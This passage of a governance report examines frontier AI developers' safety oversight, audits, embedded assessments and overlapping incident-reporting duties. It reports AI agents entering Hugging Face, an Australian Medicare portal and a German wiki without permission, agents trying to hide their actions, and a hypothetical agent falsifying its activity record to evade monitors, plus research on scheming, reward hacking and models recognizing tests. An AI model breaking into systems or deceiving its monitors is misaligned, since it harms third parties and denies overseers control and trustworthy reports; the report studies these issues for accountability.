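At Google DeepMind, if the model had reached the level that requires a safety case, the product team would have to persuade a council that the case was adequate despite the bypass. If the council did not approve the safety case, the framework would not permit general release. The framework doesn't specify whether the chief executive could overrule the council.

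In all three companies, a short record of the disagreement would be useful whatever the outcome. It could include the test result, each team's position, who made the decision and why, and the review date. If the company kept only the final approval, an investigator could not tell whether the chief executive had weighed the safety team's warning or never received it.

### Should management be able to overrule its advisers?

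An adviser whom management can ignore may offer little protection when it matters most. The chief executive hears daily from investors and customers who want the product, but not from the people a failure would hurt. California's Attorney General makes a related allegation in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. According to ITPro, he accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on the claim. OpenAI says it slows its work when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and cites its pauses in training and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

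One argument for a single decision-maker is that members of a committee can more easily avoid responsibility. If eight people approve a release that goes badly, each can say that the others seemed confident, an excuse that isn't available to a chief executive who signs alone. A group with a veto also takes on part of the job of running the company, and its members may then face the same commercial pressure as the executives they were meant to check. One person can also act faster in an emergency, because a committee has to meet first.

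That argument supports giving one person the decision, but not letting that person choose the advisers, reappoint them every year and decide without them. Accountability also requires that someone with power over the chief executive learn about a disagreement in time to act. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but the PF doesn't require management to notify the board or its committee before overruling the SAG. It also doesn't require the company to publish how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell whether management usually follows the SAG's advice.

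Anthropic's 2025 rule was better in this respect because it required the company to send the decision and the evidence to the board and the Trust before going ahead. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule without giving the SAG a veto. The chief executive would still decide, but would have to send the board written reasons for overruling the group and hold the release until the directors had read them.

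## How can a developer tell whether its commitments are being kept?

A developer can start with a list of its commitments, but people other than the owners have to check whether each one was kept. Assigning a commitment to a named owner doesn't guarantee that the work will be done, or done on time. Anthropic, for example, ran one round of its tests late.

### A register of commitments

A commitments register lists everything the developer has promised or must do by law. Each entry has an owner, a due date, a status and the evidence that would prove the commitment was met. The crosswalk shows only which control meets a requirement, so the developer uses the register to check whether someone carried out that control on time.

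These entries are for a hypothetical large developer on 20 April 2027.

| Commitment | Owner | Due date | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Send California a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use** (SB 53) | Head of safety testing | 31 March 2027 | The summary and proof that the state received it | Met on 29 March |
| **Publish the changed safety framework and a justification** (SB 53) | General counsel | 2 May 2027, 30 days after the change | A dated copy of the web page with both texts | Open |
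| **Commission a yearly outside review of compliance with the voluntary policy** | Officer in charge of the policy | 28 February 2027 | The reviewer's signed report | Overdue: the reviewer is waiting for release records |

The 30-day deadline in the second row applies only to a material change to the framework. A calendar reminder would not catch such a change, so somebody has to watch for edits and decide which ones are material.

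The evidence has to show that the company did what it promised. A meeting invitation shows that the company planned a review, but only the signed report shows that the review took place. Someone other than the person responsible for the commitment should check the evidence against it before changing its status to "met".

The register needs a new row each time a repeating duty falls due. If the developer used one row for all its quarterly summaries, recording a punctual summary in June would erase the record of a late one in March. The register should also keep the old wording of each promise, because the developer is answerable for the text that was in force at the time.

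Some promises are too vague to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve developers it assessed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" a pause. The promise's owner would first need to rewrite it so that someone could test it, for example as "The chief executive will decide within 48 hours whether to pause and will record the reasons."

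### Reports from staff

A register will be wrong if an owner marks unfinished work as finished. Suppose an engineer knows that her company ran its cyberattack tests on an older version of the model than the one it released. The file contains a test report and the status is "met", so she may be the only person who can see the problem.

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy covers reports about its voluntary framework. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators seem able to use it too. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

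In the May 2025 version of the RSP, Anthropic promised to investigate reported breaches, correct those it confirmed and document what it had done, although the RSP didn't name an investigator. A report about the officer's own conduct would go to one or more board members. For other reports, the officer would regularly update the board on substantial cases and overall trends.

The directors would therefore usually hear about a breach from the person responsible for carrying out the policy. An officer who had approved the release involved might sincerely think the breach was minor. The board could guard against this by reading a sample of the original reports.

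The policy is also narrow. AIWI notes that it isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles violations of law and other misconduct under separate policies. If the engineer worked at Anthropic, her complaint would concern cyberattack tests, which the FCF covers but the RSP's thresholds do not. She might have to work out which framework the company had broken before she knew where to report it. A company with two frameworks could instead give staff one channel and sort the reports after they arrive.

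SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

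Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. These requirements are more specific than the RSP's promise of regular updates to the board.

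An employee who sues after losing her job has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover a salesperson who overhears that a test never happened, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegality. Outside evaluators aren't employees, so their protection depends on their contracts. Breaking a purely voluntary policy doesn't in itself violate SB 53, so a company policy like Anthropic's can serve a purpose the law doesn't.

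Employees may also stay silent if they expect the company to retaliate. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality, but judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticize the company. The institute is an advocacy group, and its assessment is not a legal finding.

### Internal audit

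Employees can report only what they notice. Internal auditors, who form the third line in the three lines model, also look for problems that nobody has reported. For example, they might choose twenty people who had access to an AI model's weights and check whether each had the required approvals.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compared ways to set up an internal audit function in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found that developers already pay outsiders to test particular models and certify their security. But they saw little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole, or whether the developer complies with its safety framework.

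In this design, a chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The plan can cover the models, the systems around them or how the company makes decisions.

| Audit level | What the auditors check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Tests for dangerous abilities, and whether filters block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
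| **System** | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| **Governance** | Who makes decisions, who oversees them and how staff escalate problems | Slowly | Low | Low |
| **All three** | The whole chain from model to board | Slowly | High | Medium |

Model audits examine the source of the danger directly. But a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards can make earlier results obsolete, and a model that behaves well can still have its weights stolen. Governance audit findings stay valid longer and take less specialist knowledge to produce. But an auditor could confirm that a committee met and approved a release without learning that the committee's test results were poor.

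When choosing auditors, a company has to trade independence against security. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company and knows how it works, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to trust it with sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture: the company employs the chief audit executive and brings in specialists for particular jobs. The executive can then decide how much each specialist needs to see.

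An auditor can confirm that a rule exists by reading policies and organization charts. To learn whether staff follow it, she also needs interviews, incident records and technical evidence such as logs or code. Her access to this material creates a security risk, which the company can reduce by limiting how long she has access or by having her work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for inspecting sensitive material.

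Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three releases could happen between yearly audits. They recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules. A company might check its filters every quarter and its committees once a year, since more frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's time.

The proposal rests on auditing standards, theory and earlier research rather than a trial at a frontier developer. The table's ratings are judgements, not measured costs or delays. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work that identified likely difficulties, including the shortage of specialist expertise and the challenge of staying independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Only experience could show whether such a company's chief executive would accept an audit finding that delayed a launch.

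### What scores for published frameworks can show

Outsiders usually have only the published documents to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process.

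Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that copied its peers' best practices would have reached 75%. The researchers suggest that governance may be easier to improve because companies can borrow arrangements from older industries, while parts of AI risk analysis are still being developed.

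Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion because it describes a similar position in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role.

The study's main limitation is that it scored what companies had written rather than what they did. Anthropic's 75% doesn't measure how often its Responsible Scaling Officer has objected to a release, or whether he could safely do so. A company might have a sparse framework but careful auditors it never mentions, or it might ignore an excellent framework. The study also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

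The scoring involved judgement, but the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage. The scores predate OpenAI's FGF and the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP.

A developer could use the criteria to find commitments missing from its framework before the next revision. It needs someone with access to its records to check whether it has kept its existing commitments.

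### Audits required by law

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 could begin with the register. An auditor could choose some entries marked "met" and ask for the evidence. This would work well for a promise to test every model before release, but badly for a promise to test "where appropriate".

The auditor's independence also matters. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest.

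California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. The register would make auditors easier to identify, but registration wouldn't prove that a firm could find a flaw in a frontier model's tests. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so the register alone wouldn't cause any frontier developer to be audited.

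### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has brought in outside investigators without waiting for a law that requires audits. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and another researcher spent a total of six days on site investigating. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

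In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a programme with four assessors. Embedded assessors work inside a company with its staff and systems, whereas most earlier evaluators tested models from outside. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord.

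| Assessor | Subject | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, its outputs and monitoring records; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement |
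| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models, tests and safety documents |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions its team will investigate: whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A reassuring answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a model might behave well in every test because it recognizes the tests, so the team also wants evidence from everyday use.

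Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. If those tests miss some of this behaviour, OpenAI could sincerely report that a model had passed and still be wrong about its safety.

Apollo's terms for publishing its findings about OpenAI will affect how much the public learns. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

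Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring logs. If it can't see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. OpenAI could decline, but Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how that limits what Apollo can conclude. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

### The dispute over access

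Critics argue that the assessors have much less access than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management might not want OpenAI involved.

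Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessment team. It also notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says the assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can request formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These answers partly address the complaint about interviews, but they don't explain why assessors with "employee-like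 access" can't read Slack.

Altman's promise would be hard to enter in a commitments register because he gave no test for "employee-like". One test would be to ask the assessors in writing which relevant records an OpenAI researcher could open but they could not. By that standard, the current terms look like a partial step, though OpenAI describes them as a first phase, so it may extend them.

The dispute has become more serious since OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw. According to thezvi, the employees were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now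 be more cautious with assessors.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, offers a standard that wasn't written by OpenAI's critics for this dispute. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate problems. It also names three areas to cover first: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's programme is strong on alignment and covers some monitoring, but none of the four assessors focuses mainly on agents' permissions. Apollo's and Transluce's assignments also end after months or weeks, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a second one in early 2027.

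None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. METR might find dangerous behaviour in a training run without checking whether the Safety Advisory Group received the report that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its Responsible Scaling Policy procedures comes closer to checking compliance.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports also makes it harder for Anthropic's managers to choose a lenient one. These reviews are separate from the embedded assessments that Anthropic pledged in September. How those assessments compare with OpenAI's will depend on how long the assessors stay, whom they can question and what they can publish, the same terms that critics are now disputing.

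## What happens when one incident triggers several duties at once?

If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, its developer may have to tell a California agency, a New York regulator, the EU's AI Office and some of its customers. Each has its own definition of a reportable incident and its own deadline. Some deadlines run from when staff suspect a problem, and others from when they are sure of it. The company that the agent broke into may have no right to be told.

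### What counts, and when the clock starts

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of the weights, leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
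4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Under SB 53, deception is the only type of incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the law would not require the developer to report the theft, however serious the security failure.

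New York's amended RAISE Act has the same clause on deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version of the act was broader. The incidents it covered included the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model, according to National Law Review.

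Standard Intelligence's *Incident reporting*, a compliance vendor's guide, summarizes the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" as death, serious harm, disruption of infrastructure or infringement of fundamental rights, even if the AI caused it only indirectly. A single death qualifies, so if a man died after following a model's medical advice, the developer would probably have to report it in Europe but not in California, because no one had lost control of the model.

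Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for signatories to report serious incidents, with one deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention these breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions precedence, so a developer could argue that a breach that harmed nobody isn't a serious incident. But the Code lists cyberattacks separately from harm to people and property, so a cautious signatory would report the breach.

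| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clock starts** | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo | When the developer knows its model was involved and at least reasonably suspects that it caused the harm |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
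| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| **Later reports** | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

Pozza and colleagues describe New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that wording, a company could postpone the deadline by delaying its determination.

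The Code leaves less room for delay because a reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough to require a report. The first report may therefore be incomplete or wrong, so the Code lets signatories record what they don't yet know and send their root cause analysis later.

A developer can use one form for the New York and California reports. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items that California requires: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The first European report also has to cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response.

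A customer's product may add another reporting duty. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) separates the model developer's duty from the duty that applies to high-risk AI systems. A single failure could therefore require one report about the model and another about the product built on it.

### Contracts and voluntary targets

A contract can set a shorter deadline than any of these laws. A bank, for example, might require notice within 48 hours of a suspected security incident. But a contract normally protects only the companies that signed it, and if a stray agent breaks into another company's systems, that company may never have dealt with the developer.

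Developers can also set their own deadlines for telling the public. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI did so in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

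- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** OpenAI has set no fixed timetable. These are complex cases, including those where it may need to notify someone outside the company.

The cases most likely to involve a victim therefore have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this slowest track. Announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it could help other attackers, which is a reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim.

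### One break-in, several clocks

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and sells its models in California, New York and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, it tests an unreleased frontier model on a long programming task. The model enters a freight company's system without permission, and nobody notices.

On 4 March, a monitoring alert shows that the agent had contacted the freight company's server. The engineer on duty thinks it probably copied thousands of customer records, and on 8 March the logs confirm this. On 12 March, investigators discover that the agent also falsified its activity record to hide the break-in from the developer's monitors. At 10 a.m. on 15 March, the developer's lawyers and safety staff conclude that this deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

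| Duty | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **A bank's contract: 48 hours from suspicion** | 4 March | 6 March |
| **EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach** | 4 March, on reasonable suspicion | 9 March |
| **RAISE Act: deception** | 15 March, on determination | 10 a.m. on 18 March |
| **SB 53: deception** | 12 March, on discovery | 27 March |
| **SB 53 and RAISE Act: imminent danger** | Never, because nobody's life is at risk | None |
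| **SB 53 and RAISE Act: harm from a catastrophic risk** | Never, because nobody is hurt and the losses are far below $1 billion | None |
| **EU Code: infrastructure or death** | Never, because neither occurred | None |
| **A voluntary policy like OpenAI's** | The case goes on the slowest track | No fixed date |

The European report is due one day after the developer confirms the break-in, so lawyers who waited for the full investigation would miss the deadline. New York's deadline falls nine days before California's, even though its reporting period starts three days later.

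The company could argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only on 15 March, when it decided that the falsified record it had discovered on 12 March met the definition. That would move California's deadline to 30 March, but counting from 12 March is safer.

Neither state's reporting deadline would have started if the agent had stolen the customer records without deceiving its developer, or if the developer had been testing whether the model would deceive its monitors. In either case, a real company would have lost its customers' data, but the developer would have had to report the theft only in Europe.

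European reporting also lasts longest. If the developer sent its first report on 9 March, the next would be due by 6 April. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June. It would have to keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

None of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell the freight company. The developer should do so anyway, ideally on 4 March, because the freight company may need to block further access and warn its customers. It may also have its own legal deadlines, which it can't meet until it knows about the theft.

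The developer can manage these deadlines with a single incident file that records when staff first suspected the break-in, when they confirmed it and when they classified it. It could also require a named lawyer to decide within 24 hours of each new finding whether a report is due. The lawyer could decide that a report isn't due yet, but couldn't delay the decision until someone called a meeting.

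### OpenAI's two incident plans

OpenAI's FGF describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for AI incidents in general and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which may cover some reportable security incidents. A case under the AI plan can begin with automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or a journalist. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, notify the relevant teams and investigate the cause. OpenAI then checks whether any law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else, including under its voluntary commitments.

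The AI plan uses broad definitions suited to daily operations. An engineer can therefore open a case without knowing how California defines a critical safety incident, and the legal check comes later. This order is sensible as long as the check doesn't wait for the investigation to end. The FGF commits the developer to reporting within the required deadlines but doesn't set a time for the legal check.

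The FGF also doesn't specify who takes charge when an event could fall under either plan. Security staff usually look for intruders in their own company's systems. If OpenAI's agent enters someone else's system, they might treat it as a model behaviour problem and leave it to the safety team, while the safety team might treat it as unauthorized access and leave it to security. If each team assumed the other had opened a case, nobody would ask the lawyers whether a report was due. OpenAI could prevent this by opening such cases under both plans and naming one person to lead them.

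An event can also fit none of the categories even when it is widely known. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

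According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the activity also didn't fit neatly into the EU Code's categories of security breach and serious harm. OpenAI's misalignment framework, released 11 days after the company acknowledged the incident, has a separate category for such cases.

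### The Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim spoke first. The main dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from press reports:

- **11–13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face during a test.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses that someone has breached its systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
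- **Later in July:** OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announces changes to its safety practices, including a rewrite of the PF, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended. If the EU Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches applied and OpenAI had no reasonable suspicion before 20 July, its first report to the AI Office was due by 25 July.

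OpenAI's duty to report in California is less clear. Nobody has reported deaths or losses near $1 billion, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. The Korea Times reports that the agents tried to hide their actions. If they hid them from OpenAI, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents. The duty could apply even though the breach happened during a test, because a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to provoke deception.

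SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, which protects sensitive information but prevents the public from checking whether OpenAI or any other company filed a report or met its deadline. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services will instead give the governor and Legislature an annual summary without identifying details.

### The Medicare portal

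The second case, which went unreported for much longer, concerns a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time, except for OpenAI's publication on 16 September.

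- **19 June (18 June in the United States):** An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending enters the portal without permission and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
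- **15 September:** They confirm the weakness, inform Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
- **16 September:** OpenAI publishes its misalignment framework and six reports, none of which appears to mention Medicare.
- **19 September:** The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learn of the breach, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **24 September:** The government announces it.

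Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the agent's first access and OpenAI's email. For about the first 55 days, OpenAI may not have known what had happened. After the Hugging Face breach, it began a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, in which it found the activity. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already documented the incident.

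ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed those weeks to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI also said that its models had taken unintended actions and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. He said Sam Altman had acknowledged to him that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

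OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August and corrected it later, so its explanation would justify delaying a complete account but not staying silent. Services Australia took only five days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness after receiving the email.

OpenAI may never have faced a reporting deadline. Nobody was hurt, the losses were far below $1 billion, and the reported facts don't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 probably didn't apply. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Australian ministers described the impact as low, so OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't "serious" under the EU Code. Even if one of these rules had applied, the report would have gone to an American or European authority rather than to Services Australia.

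OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers how the company reports flaws it finds in other organizations' software, including through its own use of that software. Its email to Services Australia resembled such a report, describing a "security vulnerability" and offering a briefing and supporting evidence. A mailbox for tips may be adequate when a researcher has noticed a flaw, but when a company's own agent has already used the flaw to enter a government system, someone senior should keep phoning the agency until a responsible official answers.

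The government was slow too. The agency checked the mailbox once a day, first classified the incident as low-impact, and took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Early accounts may also need correction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that the deputy prime minister considered the agent's contact with three other Australian sites "entirely normal". The later reconstruction describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

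The tabled messages also show a conflict over when to publish. On 18 September, government staff worried that OpenAI might make the incident public within the 6 or 12 business days mentioned in its new framework. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Publishing quickly would have informed the public, but it could also have exposed the portal before the agency finished its checks. OpenAI could meet both aims by setting a deadline for telling the victim, a later one for telling the public, and a limit on how long the victim could ask it to wait.

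### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, they had not technically escaped from their test environment.

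Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself, whereas the public learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim, of the wiki from researchers and of the Medicare breach from the Australian government. But Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack and, if the earliest tests took place in early or mid-April, more than three months after those tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that reported such incidents months afterwards.

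Which developer treated its victims better depends on when staff discovered each breach and when they told the organization concerned. These dates don't establish that, because a company could warn a victim within hours but publish months later, or keep a discovery private for weeks and then publish promptly.

OpenAI has described a similar mistake at Irregular, an outside firm testing OpenAI's models, where a faulty setup gave the models access to the public internet. Whether a model escaped or somebody left the connection open makes little difference to a victim, but it can matter a great deal under SB 53, because a model that uses a connection it was given by mistake hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. Unless the model also hid what it was doing or caused severe harm, the developer might not have to report the incident to California.

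## What happens when contracts pull against safety policy?

A developer can promise a customer something that it can't deliver under its safety policy. The customer may want a use that the policy forbids, confidentiality so strict that the developer can't detect misuse, or a service guarantee that the developer would break by withdrawing a dangerous model. Lawyers have a usual remedy for each conflict, but every remedy requires at least one side to give something up.

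### Three conflicts and their remedies

The remedy for conflicts over forbidden uses is an order of precedence, which determines which document prevails. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in a version for US agencies that buy Claude through a reseller, has a similar effect. Agencies may use Claude only in ways that comply with the Usage Policy. A new version of the policy generally doesn't apply until an agency's next purchase, which gives agencies some protection against unexpected changes but gives Anthropic less control. If Anthropic discovered a new kind of misuse in March and banned it, an agency whose order ran until December could continue that use until then, unless the law required the change.

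Contracts can resolve conflicts over confidentiality with a carve-out, an exception for particular disclosures. Anthropic's terms treat an agency's prompts and Claude's answers as confidential, but let the company disclose them if a law or court requires it. This exception would cover a mandatory incident report but not a voluntary promise to publish cases of misuse, so Anthropic might need the agency's permission to reveal the details of those cases. A wider exception would solve that problem but give the customer less secrecy.

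A developer that may have to withdraw a model needs a right to suspend service. Anthropic can suspend or end a federal agency's access immediately, on notice, if the agency breaches the terms. It can also suspend access temporarily if it reasonably believes the service is at risk or under attack. But it also promises to keep performing the contract while a dispute with the agency is unresolved. If Anthropic suspended an agency for breaching the terms by using Claude for mass surveillance, the agency could deny the accusation and cite that promise. The agency might well win, because Anthropic's right to suspend for a breach applies only as far as federal law on contract disputes permits.

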